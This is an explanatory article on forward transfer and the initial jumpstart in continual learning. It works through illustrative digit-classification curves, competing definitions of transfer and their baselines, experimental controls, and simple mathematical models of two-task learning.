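# Forward transfer and the initial jumpstart in sequential learning: when earlier tasks raise starting accuracy on later ones

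## Sequential training and starting accuracy on a new task

Sequential learning, usually called continual learning, trains one learner on a series of tasks in order, usually without full access to the data from earlier tasks. Take a small neural network that classifies pictures of digits from 0 to 9. It starts from random weights and trains on handwritten digits, then on photographs of house numbers. Before training it on receipts, an experimenter tests it on digits cut from scanned shop receipts, and it classifies 45% of them correctly. Random guessing would get 10%. These figures are illustrative, but the set-up is ordinary. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) mentions handwritten digits and house-number digits as two tasks that might go into one sequence.

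Handwriting, house numbers and receipts are three domains, meaning bodies of data with their own statistics. Training on any one of them is a task. In *Continual Learning for Robotics*, Lesort, Lomonaco and colleagues (2019) describe a task as a period in which the objective stays constant and the data distribution may stay the same, a loose definition that is typical of the field. The 45% is test accuracy, the share of correct answers on examples held out of training. The 10% is the chance level, the score expected from guessing with no knowledge beyond the list of possible answers.

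A starting score means little unless it is compared with chance. The reasoning task in *Shortcut Solutions Learned by Transformers Impair Continual Compositional Reasoning* (2026) has two possible answers per question, so chance is 50% and a starting accuracy of 45% would be slightly worse than guessing. *Drift-adaptive Representation Preservation for Domain-Incremental Learning* (2026) uses the DomainNet benchmark, a collection of images in 345 classes that recur across six domains, such as clip art and sketches. A uniform guess there is right about 0.3% of the time, so a starting accuracy of 45% would be excellent.

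### Three changes to a learning curve

Once training on the receipts begins, the experimenter can keep testing and plot a learning curve, which shows test accuracy against the amount of training so far. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, note that one could test as often as after every training example. To see how the earlier tasks affected the curve, the experimenter needs to compare it with the curve of a fresh learner, which is the same kind of network trained on the receipts without first training on the handwriting and the house numbers.

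Earlier training can raise the start of the curve, make it rise more steeply, or raise its final level. The increase in starting accuracy is the jumpstart, here 45 minus 10, or 35 percentage points. The three effects can occur separately, as some invented curves show, though people often speak as if they occur together.

| Learner | Accuracy before training | Steps to reach 80% | Final accuracy |
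|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh learner | 10% | 1,000 | 90% |
| Higher start only | 45% | 1,000 | 90% |
| Faster rise only | 10% | 300 | 90% |
| Higher end only | 10% | 1,000 | 93% |
| Higher start, lower end | 45% | 1,000 | 86% |

Earlier training could raise starting accuracy without any other benefit. Perhaps it taught the network to read only the clearest receipts, which any network would learn to read in its first few hundred steps. A fresh network would then catch up, and the previously trained network's accuracy curve would be flatter because it started higher. If the network has useful internal features but has not yet learned which answer goes with which feature, we would expect it to start at chance and improve faster than a fresh network. Earlier training might also help only with smudged or faded digits, in which case the benefit would not appear until both networks had mastered the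 rest.

Existing research covers part of the table's last row, which may seem counterintuitive. *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training* (2019) studies networks that continue training from earlier weights and generalize worse than networks trained from scratch. Its simplest set-up splits one dataset at random into two equal halves and presents them in turn. The halves are about as closely related as two datasets can be, so a poor match between old and new data cannot explain worse generalization in this set-up.

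Experimenters commonly report only how long a network takes to reach some threshold, such as 90% accuracy. A network that starts at 45% can reach the threshold early without learning any faster, because it has less to learn. Reaching it early may still be useful, but the time alone doesn't show whether the network started at a higher accuracy, learned faster, or both.

### Forward transfer, backward transfer and forgetting

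Forward transfer is the effect of earlier tasks on performance or learning on a later one. Backward transfer is the change in performance on an earlier task caused by training on later ones. Either can be positive or negative. Suppose the network scored 96% on handwriting just after its first task and scores 90% after training on the receipts. This six-point loss is negative backward transfer, or forgetting. A rise to 97% would be positive backward transfer. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato use "catastrophic forgetting" only for large losses.

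The term "forward transfer" is more ambiguous because researchers apply it to different parts of the learning curve, so they can disagree about whether it occurred even when they agree on the whole curve. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato measure it at the start, by testing the network on the next task before training on that task. In *Separating the what and how of compositional computation to enable reuse* (2025), positive forward transfer means that the network's test loss, a measure of its error, falls faster after training on another task than it does from scratch. Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Is forgetting less a good inductive bias for forward transfer?*, count any saving in data or computation, or better final performance. Meng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Transfer in Continual Learning*, explicitly separate success before training from help during learning, and study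 only the help.

How can one network show gains on future tasks, gains on old ones and forgetting? The reason is that the same weights produce its answers to everything. Training on receipts adjusts those weights to reduce the error on receipts, and the adjustment also alters what the network does with handwriting. If $g$ is the gradient of the receipt loss, training moves the weights a small step of size $\alpha$ in the direction $-g$. To a first approximation, the loss on handwriting then changes by

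$$-\alpha \langle g, g_{\text{hand}} \rangle,$$

where $g_{\text{hand}}$ is the gradient of the handwriting loss at the same weights. When the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, their inner product is positive and the handwriting loss falls as well. When they point against each other, it rises, and the network begins to forget. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato build their training method on the sign of this product, which they use to spot updates that would damage an old task.

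The same arithmetic applies to a task the network has not yet trained on. Each training step on house numbers also raises or lowers the network's loss on receipts, and the sum of these changes is the effect of house-number training on its starting loss on receipts. An update can help one task that is not being trained and harm another, so the same steps that give the network a head start on receipts may also worsen its performance on handwriting.

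Van de Ven and colleagues recount that in 1986 Geoffrey Hinton and co-workers speculated that the many small updates for a new task might mostly cancel out in their effect on old ones and do little harm, but the updates did not cancel out. The term "catastrophic" dates from 1989, when Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen used it to describe how much worse their simple networks forgot than people do. Giving every task its own network is one sure way to prevent forgetting, but it also prevents transfer, since what one network learns about handwriting can't help another with the receipts.

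### What the tasks must share

Whether shared weights give a jumpstart depends on which weights are shared. *Disentangling Transfer in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses the standard terms "backbone" for the hidden layers that turn an input into internal features and "head" for the last layer, which turns those features into an output. A multi-head network has a separate head for each task, while a single-head network uses the same head for all tasks.

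Suppose the third task is to tell apart the letters A to J instead of reading receipts. Chance is still 10%. After two rounds of digits, the backbone probably has features for strokes, loops and corners, which should be useful for letters. But the ten letters need ten new outputs, and the weights leading to them are random, so the loop feature is as likely to favor "F" as "B". Shuffling the letters among the outputs would give an equally likely random head, so the average accuracy over many such heads is exactly chance, even if the features separate the letters perfectly. A single random head can score above or below that. A starting score of 10% is therefore no evidence that the earlier tasks were useless.

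Harun and Kanan (2025), in *A Good Start Matters*, address the jump in training loss at the start of each new task. The loss jumps because new classes usually get random output weights, which do not match the features the network already has. Harun and Kanan instead calculate the new weights from the features of the incoming examples, using the average feature vector of each class and the overall spread of the features. This takes no gradient steps and can give the network a good score almost at once. But the calculation uses labelled examples of the new task, so the score is no longer a jumpstart in the strict sense.

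Chen and colleagues use a related procedure to test the features separately. When a new task arrives, they freeze the backbone, fit a temporary head to a few labelled examples per class, and test the result. Here too, the network has seen some of the new task before the test. The procedure measures how useful the features are rather than how well the whole network performs on arrival.

With the receipts, none of this is necessary, because the labels are still 0 to 9 and the existing head already links features to digits. Only the look of the pictures has changed. If the features respond to a printed 7 roughly as they did to a handwritten one, the network answers correctly with no further training.

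A shared head makes a jumpstart possible but does not guarantee one. In one version of Split MNIST, a popular benchmark that introduces handwritten digits two at a time, the network classifies each digit as even or odd. It trains first on 0 and 1, then on 2 and 3. The labels and the head stay the same, but the shape of a 0 gives no information about whether a 2 is even. Permuted MNIST also keeps the labels the same, but it scrambles the pixels of every image by a new fixed rule for each task, which destroys nearly all the visible features the tasks had in common.

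### Three settings

Van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias (2022), in *Three types of incremental learning*, divide sequential learning into three settings, based on whether task identity is given at test time and, if not, whether the learner must infer it. They consider the word "task" problematic because the literature gives it several meanings, and prefer "context". The usual choice of output head and the likely starting accuracy both depend on the setting.

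| Setting | What the learner must do | Usual output head | Accuracy before training on the new task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task-incremental | Solve a known task, such as telling cows from horses | One head per task | About chance |
| Domain-incremental | Solve the same problem on different-looking inputs | One shared head with fixed labels | Possibly well above chance |
| Class-incremental | Choose among all classes so far, such as cats, dogs, cows and horses | One shared head with a growing set of classes | At or below chance |

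In class-incremental learning, starting accuracy on a new task can be worse than guessing. A network that has learned only cats and dogs has well-trained outputs for those two animals and untrained ones for cows and horses, so it will probably label a cow "cat" or "dog". Its accuracy on the new animals may be close to zero, while random guessing among the four would get 25%.

*Dark Experience for General Continual Learning* (2020) concludes that transfer to a task before training on it is impossible when every task brings new classes, and that measuring it makes sense only in the domain-incremental setting, provided the inputs don't change too disruptively. This seems right when the labels are bare numbers, but it is too strong when the learner receives a description of what the labels mean. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato suggest that a task could come with a paragraph explaining how to solve it.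 CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and captions, comes close to this in practice. It can compare an image with any written phrase, so an experimenter can give it a new class by typing the name.

The name of a setting also does not always reveal the output head. Meng and colleagues call their setting task-incremental, but it does not fit the definition above because they train a single set of weights and give the model no task identity when it answers. Their language models write answers as text, so they can use one output layer for every task. Chen and colleagues assume that task identity is known, yet use a shared head for one family of benchmarks, where the classes stay the same from year to year. Interpreting a starting score therefore requires checking both the labels and the output head.

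The CLEAR benchmarks, which Lin, Shi and colleagues (2022) introduced in *The CLEAR Benchmark*, use photographs that people uploaded between 2004 and 2014. The 11 classes, including computers, cameras and a catch-all background class, stay fixed while the objects in them change over the decade. Lin and colleagues propose testing a model on the next period's images before it trains on them, which directly measures starting accuracy in conditions like those a deployed model would face.

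### Pretraining and the credit for a high start

So far the network has begun with random weights. Most current models begin with pretraining, a long first round of training on broad data before the sequence of tasks starts. *Beyond Static Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes pretraining for language models as predicting the next piece of text across books, websites and academic papers. Image classifiers are often pretrained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs.

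A pretrained model may do well on a task before sequential training reaches it. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) notes that vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements, can perform strongly on unseen tasks before any training in the sequence. The baseline should then be the pretrained model's score before the first task rather than chance, and *Simple Recipe Works* bases its measure of forward transfer on that score. *DIMoE-Adapters* (2026) likewise records CLIP's accuracy before the first domain of its sequence.

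The choice of baseline can change whether forward transfer appears positive or negative. Suppose the digit network had been pretrained and already scored 38% on receipts before training on handwriting. Its later 45% would still be 35 points above chance, but the two digit tasks would have added only seven of those points. If it had scored 44% after training on handwriting, the house numbers would have added only one point. If the pretrained network had instead scored 52% before the digit tasks, the same 45% would be a loss of seven points, which is negative forward transfer even though the accuracy is still more than four times chance.

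## How forward and backward transfer are measured

Measures of transfer reduce the difference between two learning curves, an experienced network's and a fresh learner's, to a single number. Suppose the experimenter trains two digit networks on the receipts for 1,000 steps and tests each of them three times, with these illustrative results:

| Learner | Step 0 | Step 100 | Step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
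| Fresh | 10% | 60% | 90% |
| Experienced | 45% | 75% | 88% |

The experienced network starts far ahead and finishes slightly behind. For these two curves, different formulas for "forward transfer" give scores from +35 to −45.

### Five measures from reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards for what its actions achieve, without being shown the correct action. *Transfer Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (Taylor and Stone, 2009) describes five measures of transfer for such agents. These measures also work for the digit networks, with accuracy in place of reward.

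The jumpstart is again 35 points, and it would be the same if the network stayed at 45%. Taylor and Stone object that the measure leaves out learning altogether.

Final performance, or "asymptotic performance" in their terms, is two points lower for the experienced network. It can be hard to tell when a learner has stopped improving. Three tests are too few to show whether the fresh network has levelled off at 90%, and some learners take impractically long to level off. Comparing only final performance also misses cases where two learners reach the same level with very different amounts of data.

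Total reward is the area under the learning curve. If straight lines join the three test results, the fresh network's area, divided by the number of steps, is

$$\frac{1}{1000}\left(100\cdot\frac{0.10+0.60}{2}+900\cdot\frac{0.60+0.90}{2}\right)=0.71.$$

The same sum for the experienced network gives about 0.79. These averages over the whole of training reflect both the starting accuracy and the speed of learning, but they also depend on when the experimenter stops. If both networks stayed at their final accuracies, the fresh one would be two percentage points more accurate at every step, and its total would overtake the experienced network's after about 4,200 more steps. The experimenter would therefore find positive transfer at step 1,000 but negative transfer at step 10,000. For this reason, Taylor and Stone recommend total reward for tasks with a well-defined duration.

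The transfer ratio is the difference in area divided by the fresh learner's area, here 0.0835 / 0.71, or about 0.12. It depends on duration too, and would have been 0.71 after only 100 steps. It also depends on where the accuracy scale begins, so subtracting the 10% chance level from every accuracy raises the ratio from 0.12 to 0.14, although neither network has changed. Taylor and Stone hoped to see the ratio used more, but none of the papers they surveyed had used it.

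Time to threshold is the amount of training a learner needs to reach a chosen level. The experienced network reaches 80% at about step 446 and the fresh one at step 700. But the fresh network reaches 88% first, at step 940 against 1,000. The two curves cross at about 86.5%, so any threshold above that reverses the result. One can report times for a range of thresholds, but that produces another curve instead of the single number intended.

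*Shortcut Solutions Learned by Transformers Impair Continual Compositional Reasoning* uses a version of this measure without a fresh learner. It divides the number of epochs (passes through the training data) a model needs to reach 90% accuracy on its first task by the number it needs on its second. A ratio of 1 means no transfer. This works only if the tasks are equally hard, since an easier second task would also raise the ratio.

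The comparisons so far count only the training steps on receipts. If the handwriting and the house numbers took 2,000 steps, the experienced network needed about 2,446 steps in total to reach 80%, against 700 for the fresh one. Taylor and Stone distinguish "target task time", which ignores the earlier training, from "total time", which includes it. Total time is the fairer measure when someone chose the earlier tasks to teach the last one, while target task time suits a learner that had already trained on them for other reasons. Most of the methods in their survey relied on a human to choose the earlier tasks, yet were evaluated without counting the time spent on them.

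### The accuracy matrix

With several tasks, an experimenter needs a record of how each stage of training affects every task. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato test the network on all $T$ tasks each time it finishes one. They put the results in a matrix $R$, where $R_{i,j}$ is the test accuracy on task $j$ after training on task $i$. For the three digit tasks it might look like this, with an extra row for the random starting weights:

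| After training on | Handwriting | House numbers | Receipts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Handwriting | 96% | 30% | 40% |
| House numbers | 93% | 85% | 45% |
| Receipts | 90% | 87% | 88% |

The last test on task $i$ before the network trains on it gives $R_{i-1,i}$. A network with random weights would score $\bar{b}_i$. The difference is the jumpstart on task $i$, and forward transfer is the average over every task except the first, which has no predecessors:

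$$\text{FWT}=\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=2}^{T}\left(R_{i-1,i}-\bar{b}_i\right).$$

The house numbers contribute 30 − 10 = 20 points and the receipts 45 − 10 = 35, so forward transfer is 27.5 points. Backward transfer compares the accuracy on each task at the very end, $R_{T,i}$, with the accuracy just after the network trained on it, $R_{i,i}$. The score is the average of the first minus the second over every task except the last, which has no later tasks to affect it.

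Accuracy falls from 96% to 90% on handwriting and rises from 85% to 87% on house numbers, so backward transfer is (−6 + 2)/2 = −2 points. This average doesn't show that accuracy fell on one task and rose on the other.

Forward and backward transfer need to be read alongside the average accuracy at the end of the sequence, which is 88.3% here. *Dark Experience for General Continual Learning* warns that any method that holds back learning on the current task can have high backward transfer and low final accuracy. In an extreme case, a network stops learning after the handwriting task, and its accuracies stay at 96%, 30% and 40%. Its backward transfer is zero, which is better than −2, and its forward transfer is 25 points, almost as good as before, but its average accuracy is only 55.3%.

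Backward transfer also depends on how well the network learned a task the first time. If it had reached only 80% on handwriting at first and still ended at 90%, the six-point loss would become a ten-point gain, with the same accuracy at the end. *What Is the Influence of Task Order in Continual Learning?* (2026) documents this effect in motion forecasting. Networks that start with the smallest task fit it badly, and their later improvement on it then dominates the backward transfer score. The study averages backward transfer over all three later stages of a four-task sequence. The first task is the only earlier task at the first of these stages, one of two at the next and one of three at the last, so its weight is

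$$\frac{1}{3}\left(1+\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{3}\right)=\frac{11}{18},$$

which is more than the other tasks have together.

Formulas for forgetting also differ slightly. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Continual Learning*, subtract the current accuracy on a task from its best earlier accuracy. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning*, include the final accuracy when finding the best, so a task that improves has zero forgetting rather than negative forgetting. For the digit tasks, average forgetting is two points by the first formula and three by the second.

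Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's forward transfer measures the joint effect of all the earlier tasks. It doesn't use the network's 40% accuracy on receipts after handwriting alone, which shows that house numbers added only five of the 35 points. *A Domain-Agnostic Approach for Characterization of Lifelong Learning Systems* (2023) measures such steps with a ratio, dividing performance on one task after the system learns another by performance before. Handwriting raises accuracy on house numbers from 10% to 30%, so the ratio is 3, where 1 would mean no effect. The ratio is computed only the first time the system encounters a pair of tasks, and it can differ by direction, since handwriting may help with house numbers more than the reverse. A ratio also makes gains from a low start look large. The same 20-point gain from a start of 45% would give a ratio of only 1.4.

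### How the baseline can reverse the sign

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato subtract the accuracy of an untrained network. The March 2026 survey of language models by Chen and colleagues gives a formula that looks almost identical,

$$\text{FWT}=\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=2}^{T}\left(a_{i-1,i}-b_i\right),$$

where $a$ plays the role of $R$. But here $b_i$ is the performance of a model trained only on task $i$. For the receipts, that is the fresh learner at the end of its training, so the result is 45 − 90 = −45 points instead of +35.

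This version can be positive only if a network that has never trained on receipts beats one that has. Even a very useful head start will normally count as negative transfer, so a negative value isn't evidence that the earlier tasks did harm. Chen and colleagues interpret a positive value as a sign that earlier knowledge speeds up adaptation, but the formula doesn't measure speed. It is still useful for measuring how far the network is from a specialist when it starts the task.

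Wang and colleagues use the specialist as a baseline too, but they subtract its accuracy from the accuracy after training on the new task, $R_{i,i}$. This gives 88 − 90 = −2. In Taylor and Stone's terms it is a difference in final performance, though Wang and colleagues also call it forward transfer. So does *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?* (2026), which interprets a negative value as a loss of plasticity. Two choices of accuracy and two choices of baseline make four possible differences:

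| Accuracy on receipts | Minus an untrained network (10%) | Minus a network trained only on receipts (90%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training on them (45%) | +35, the jumpstart | −45, the distance from a specialist |
| After training on them (88%) | +78, everything the network has learned | −2, the difference in final performance |

Liu and colleagues report two of these four for the same runs, the jumpstart and the difference in final performance, and the two sometimes have opposite signs. One of their methods combines replay, which mixes stored examples from earlier tasks into training, with a technique that pulls the features of successive tasks together. This method scores −1.46 on the jumpstart and +1.47 on final performance. These differences are small, since each test set has only 200 examples and one percentage point of accuracy is two answers. Still, either score alone would give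 a reader the wrong idea of the other.

Researchers have not settled on one definition of forward transfer. *Continual Learning in Medical Image Analysis* (2023) lists several formulas. *Brain-Inspired Hierarchical Modularity for General Continual Learning* (2026) defines its baseline only as "an untrained or reference model", so forward transfer in the digit example could be either +35 or −45. *Continual Learning for Sequential Personalization of Small Language Models* (2026) includes the pretrained model's score in its formula as $a_{0,j}$, the accuracy on task $j$ before the sequence begins. In *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning* (2026), Seth, Shah and colleagues instead compare the starting score with the agent's final score on the previous task.

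Yin, Li and Xiong (2022), in *ConTinTin*, instead measure the effect of adding more earlier tasks. They train a language model on a random chain of tasks and then on a target task, repeat this with $i$ more tasks before the target, and subtract the first target score from the second. They average the difference over many random chains and all the target tasks. Because both models have trained on earlier tasks, the difference shows whether additional tasks keep helping, but not whether having any earlier tasks is better than having none.

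### The whole curve, or the features alone

Wołczyk, Pascanu and colleagues (2021), in *Continual World*, a benchmark of simulated robot-arm tasks, define forward transfer by area. If $\text{AUC}_i$ is the average success rate while the agent trains on task $i$, and $\text{AUC}_i^b$ is the same average for an agent that trains on that task alone, then

$$\text{FT}_i=\frac{\text{AUC}_i-\text{AUC}_i^b}{1-\text{AUC}_i^b}.$$

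For the receipts this is (0.7935 − 0.71)/(1 − 0.71), or about 0.29. The denominator is the gap between the fresh learner and an ideal one that answers perfectly from the first step, so the earlier tasks closed 29% of that gap. One advantage over the transfer ratio is that subtracting chance from every accuracy, and from the maximum of 1, doesn't change the result. However, scores can't exceed 1 but can fall well below −1. An experienced network that failed completely on the receipts would score about −2.4, so one bad task can cancel several good ones in the average.

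*A Survey of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats this area comparison as the standard definition in its field. The measure is sensible when speed matters, but it doesn't separate a jumpstart from faster learning. In *Continual World*, every task has its own head, so there is little reason to expect a jumpstart, and a positive score mostly reflects faster learning. With a shared head, a positive score could reflect either. Wołczyk and colleagues acknowledge that the score depends on the learning algorithm's settings. For example, a low learning rate would slow the fresh network and leave more room for earlier tasks to help.

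*CLEVA-Compass* (2021) lists two related measures. Learning curve area is the average accuracy over the first few batches of a new task. Online codelength is the model's total prediction loss, in bits, when it predicts each new portion of the data before training on it. The total is lower for a model that starts well or learns quickly.

All of these measures follow a network through its ordinary training on the new task, which is a problem when the training method protects old tasks. Elastic weight consolidation, for instance, penalizes changes to weights that mattered earlier, so a network may learn the new task slowly even if its features suit that task perfectly. The few-shot probe from the 2023 study by Chen and colleagues avoids this problem by fitting a temporary head to frozen features, separately from the network's own training on the new task. They train the head, a linear classifier,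 for 100 epochs on $k$ labelled examples per class, with $k$ set to 5, 10, 20 or 100 on most of their benchmarks.

Chen and colleagues say that earlier measures, unlike the probe, are taken after the learner has trained on the new task. They include Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's measure, which seems to be a mistake, because $R_{i-1,i}$ is measured before that training. The better reason to prefer a probe to $R_{i-1,i}$ is that a network with an untrained head can score poorly even when its features are useful for the new task. *Bayesian Structure Adaptation for Continual Learning* (2019) recommends a linear classifier on the features for this reason, after its networks scored near 10% on scrambled digits they had not yet trained on.

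The probe's score also needs a baseline, because it is a raw accuracy. Suppose the probe reaches 72% on the experienced network's features after ten labelled receipts per digit. A linear classifier on random features might already reach 40%, or 70% if the images are very clean. The experimenter has to run the same probe on a fresh network to know how much the earlier tasks contributed.

### Headroom

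Headroom is the gap between what a learner achieves on a task without transfer and the best it could achieve. If perfect accuracy on the receipts is possible, the fresh network has 90 points of headroom at step 0 and 10 at step 1,000. If the receipts were so clean that the fresh network finished at 99.5%, earlier tasks could raise final accuracy by at most half a point, so finding no improvement would not show that those tasks were useless. The jumpstart could still be large, because headroom at the start is separate from headroom at the end. A pretrained model that already scores 98% before the sequence begins has little headroom at either point.

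Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, a benchmark for AI agents, admit a task only if systems begin well below the maximum. They then divide each gain by the headroom:

$$\hat{g}=\frac{\bar{r}_{\text{with}}-\bar{r}_{\text{without}}}{r_{\max}-\bar{r}_{\text{without}}},$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the average reward with or without earlier experience. Education researchers had already used a normalized gain of this kind, and the formula in *Continual World* has the same form with a maximum of 1. The jumpstart on receipts becomes 35/90, or 0.39. Taylor and Stone had complained that none of their measures allowed comparisons between domains, and a fraction of the available headroom is at least a common scale.

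Normalized gain is still unreliable when the baseline is close to the maximum. With a baseline of 98%, a one-point change in accuracy becomes a normalized gain of plus or minus 0.5, and on a test set of 200 examples one point is only two answers. Averaging that score with others gives noise as much weight as real gains on other tasks. At a baseline of 100% the formula is undefined, and Wołczyk and colleagues leave out trivial tasks for that reason. The maximum may also be a guess. If one receipt in 20 is illegible, the real maximum is about 95%, and a formula that assumes 100% understates the gain.

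### Controls

To support a claim of transfer, a study needs to compare the learner with an otherwise identical one that has not trained on the earlier tasks. It also needs to test several task orders and random seeds, and check whether learned answer formats or leaked data explain the gain.

The fresh learner should have the same architecture, training data and number of steps on the new task, and the experimenter should tune its settings with equal care. Even then, it has had less training overall as well as none on the earlier tasks, so either difference could affect the result. *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (2026) uses a stricter comparison. Two copies of a language model play a simple button game. One copy's rewards depend on its answers, while the other, "yoked" copy receives the same rewards in the same order regardless of what it answers. Both then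 learn a new game. Because both copies had the same amount of training and reward, a difference in how fast they learn is evidence about the effect of control over the rewards. A second experiment also gives both copies identical answers, written in advance. Reference copies that had no reward learning help show whether one copy gained or the other lost. For the digit networks, a similar control might train for 2,000 steps on handwriting and house numbers with shuffled labels.

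Task order can matter more than the method under test. *What Is the Influence of Task Order in Continual Learning?* ran all 24 orders of four tasks and found that order explained 65% to 91% of the variation in backward transfer and in error on the current task. The choice of first task accounted for 90% to 99% of this effect. In the 2026 survey by Chen and colleagues, plain sequential training of one language model ended with an average score of 34.5 in one order and 55.8 in another. An experimenter can try every order of four tasks, but ten tasks have more than 3.6 million orders. As a practical compromise, *MedCL-Bench* (2026) runs eight random orders and resamples them to compute a 95% confidence interval for the average score.

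A random seed fixes the network's initial weights and the shuffling of its data. Runs with different seeds can give different results even when the tasks and their order are identical, so experiments need to vary seeds and orders separately. Wołczyk and colleagues typically use 20 seeds with confidence intervals, because reinforcement learning is less stable than training on labelled examples. Without such repeats, rankings of methods can be unreliable. In the study of task orders, the best method's lead over the runner-up on backward transfer and current-task error exceeded the ordinary variation between repeated runs in only 2 to 11 of the 24 orders.

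Transfer is also harder to measure in language models because a program usually has to find the answer in a model's text before marking it. A model may score higher on a new task only because it now writes its answers where the program looks. *Same Answer, New Box* (2026) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on multiple-choice benchmarks outside the training domain. The average gain was 22.5 points with the standard scoring programs, but 4.0 points when a single fixed program scored the same outputs from both models, so changes in format accounted for 82% of the gain. The study could not establish a stable figure for format's share of the gain on other kinds of benchmark. Better formatting helps anyone who needs readable answers, but it is not evidence that the model has carried over knowledge of the subject.

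Differences in answer format can also look like negative transfer. *OraclePhys* (2026) trained language models on structural mechanics with different kinds of answer, then asked all of them for rankings, which some had never produced in training. Two of the trained models scored below the untrained one. When every model was given the same two worked examples in its prompt, both deficits disappeared, while the untrained model's score barely changed. *How2Everything* (2026) tested for the effect of format by applying the same reinforcement learning to earlier and later versions of one pretrained model. The gain grew from 3.6 points with 10% of pretraining complete to 20.3 points at the end. Since even a weak model should be able to learn a format, this suggests that most of the gain came from something other than format.

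Leaked test data is the simplest cause of a false jumpstart. If some of the test receipts were among the earlier training images, the network may just remember them. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared its 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items by searching for identical stretches of text, retrieving near-duplicates, and comparing meanings. The last two checks matter because a close paraphrase can reveal an answer without sharing a long phrase with the test.

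Transfer requires tasks to have something in common, so overlap between them is not always a leak. *GDPevo* (2026) notes that in business tasks, an agent can improve by reusing a template if the training tasks demonstrate the whole test procedure. If the training tasks are unrelated to the test, a lack of improvement shows only that there was nothing to transfer. *GDPevo* spreads individual rules across five training tasks and recombines them in five test tasks, and its designers specify in advance which parts of each test the training should help with.

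## What mathematical models predict

Learning one task does not always raise starting accuracy on another, even when the two have something in common. A linear model of two tasks, with no noise, no hidden layers and ample data, illustrates why.

### One set of weights for two tasks

Each input is a list of numbers $x$. The inputs are isotropic: every number has mean 0 and variance 1, and no two are correlated. The correct answer is $a\cdot x$ in task A and $b\cdot x$ in task B, where $a$ and $b$ are vectors of length 1. Their overlap $r=a\cdot b$ is 1 for identical tasks and 0 for unrelated ones. The learner has a single vector of weights $w$ and answers $w\cdot x$, so its average squared error on task B is the squared distance

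$$L_B(w)=\lVert w-b\rVert^2.$$

A fresh learner with zero weights has a loss of 1. Full training on task A gives $w=a$, so the loss on task B starts at

$$\lVert a-b\rVert^2=2-2r,$$

which is below 1 only if $r$ exceeds 1/2. With an overlap of 0.8, task B starts at 0.4, a clear head start. With an overlap of 0.3 it starts at 1.4, and the learner would have started better without task A.

The harm comes from the part of $a$ at right angles to $b$. At an overlap of 0.3, the part of $a$ along $b$ cuts the error in that direction from 1 to 0.49, but the part at right angles adds 0.91 because the learner now responds to input features that don't matter in task B. At an overlap of 0.8, these two errors are 0.04 and 0.36.

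Task A changes the loss at which training on task B begins, but not the proportion of the loss that gradient descent removes at each step. If that proportion is 10%, the learner with the 0.8 overlap stays about nine steps ahead of the fresh one, the learner with the 0.3 overlap stays about three steps behind it, and all three losses approach zero.

The threshold of 1/2 depends on the baseline. A fresh learner with random weights of length 1 would have an average loss of 2 on task B, so any positive overlap would improve the start.

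The starting loss on task B also depends on how far training on task A went. Starting from zero, the weights move in a straight line towards $a$, so partial training leaves them at $ka$, with $k$ between 0 and 1. The loss on task B is then $1-2kr+k^2$, which is smallest at $k=r$. With an overlap of $r=0.3$, stopping at $k=0.3$ gives a loss of 0.91, compared with 1 for a fresh start. Finishing task A raises the loss to 1.4.

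Partial training matters in the other direction too. At $w=ka$ the loss on task A is $(1-k)^2$. A small step of size $\varepsilon$ towards $b$ changes it by approximately

$$-2\varepsilon(1-k)(r-k).$$

For $k$ below 1, this is a reduction only if $r$ exceeds $k$, which means that training on task B initially improves performance on task A if the overlap is larger than the fraction of $a$ that the learner has already acquired. Suppose the overlap is 0.8 and the learner has acquired half of $a$. Its loss on task A falls from 0.25 to 0.20 over the first third of the way to $b$, then rises to 0.40 by the time it has mastered task B.

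If the learner had finished learning task A, its loss on that task would be zero, and any movement away from $a$ would raise it. Training on a new task can therefore improve performance on an old one only if the old one was not fully learned, however similar the two tasks are.

### Similar inputs, similar answers

A single measure of overlap between tasks does not distinguish shared input features from a shared readout, the final step from features to answer. Lee, Goldt and Saxe (2021), in *Continual Learning in the Teacher-Student Setup*, give examples of tasks that may share only one of these. Sorting digits into odd and even, then into small and large, could use the same features with a different readout. Counting blue squares and then red circles needs different features but could use the same readout.

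Lee and colleagues use a teacher-student model, in which one network, the student, learns from correct answers supplied by another, the teacher. There are two tasks, each with its own teacher. In the simplest case, each teacher has one hidden unit and the student has two, so the student has room for both tasks. The student sees a new random example at every step and gets a new output head when the teacher changes. Lee and colleagues derive equations that predict the student's error throughout training for networks with a very large number of inputs, and simulations with 10,000 inputs closely match them.

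In this model, forgetting is worst when the two teachers' features are moderately similar, as earlier experiments on image classifiers had found. Lee and colleagues suggest that the student can easily devote separate hidden units to unrelated teachers but has more trouble separating correlated ones. When the features are identical, the student's error on the old task rises quickly after the switch, then falls to a fairly low level.

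Lee and colleagues measure transfer as the drop in error on the second task since the switch. This measure is zero at the switch by definition, so it cannot capture a jumpstart, and it does not compare the student with a fresh learner. Students with similar teachers improve faster just after the switch, but all students then reach a plateau, and only those whose teachers are almost unrelated leave it and master the second task. According to Lee and colleagues, a student starting from random weights would also have mastered it.

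In simulations of much wider networks, transfer depended on how similar the two tasks' readouts were, even when the features were identical and each task had its own head. Lee and colleagues think that the first task's readout influences which features the hidden layer learns, so giving each task a new head doesn't completely remove that readout's effect.

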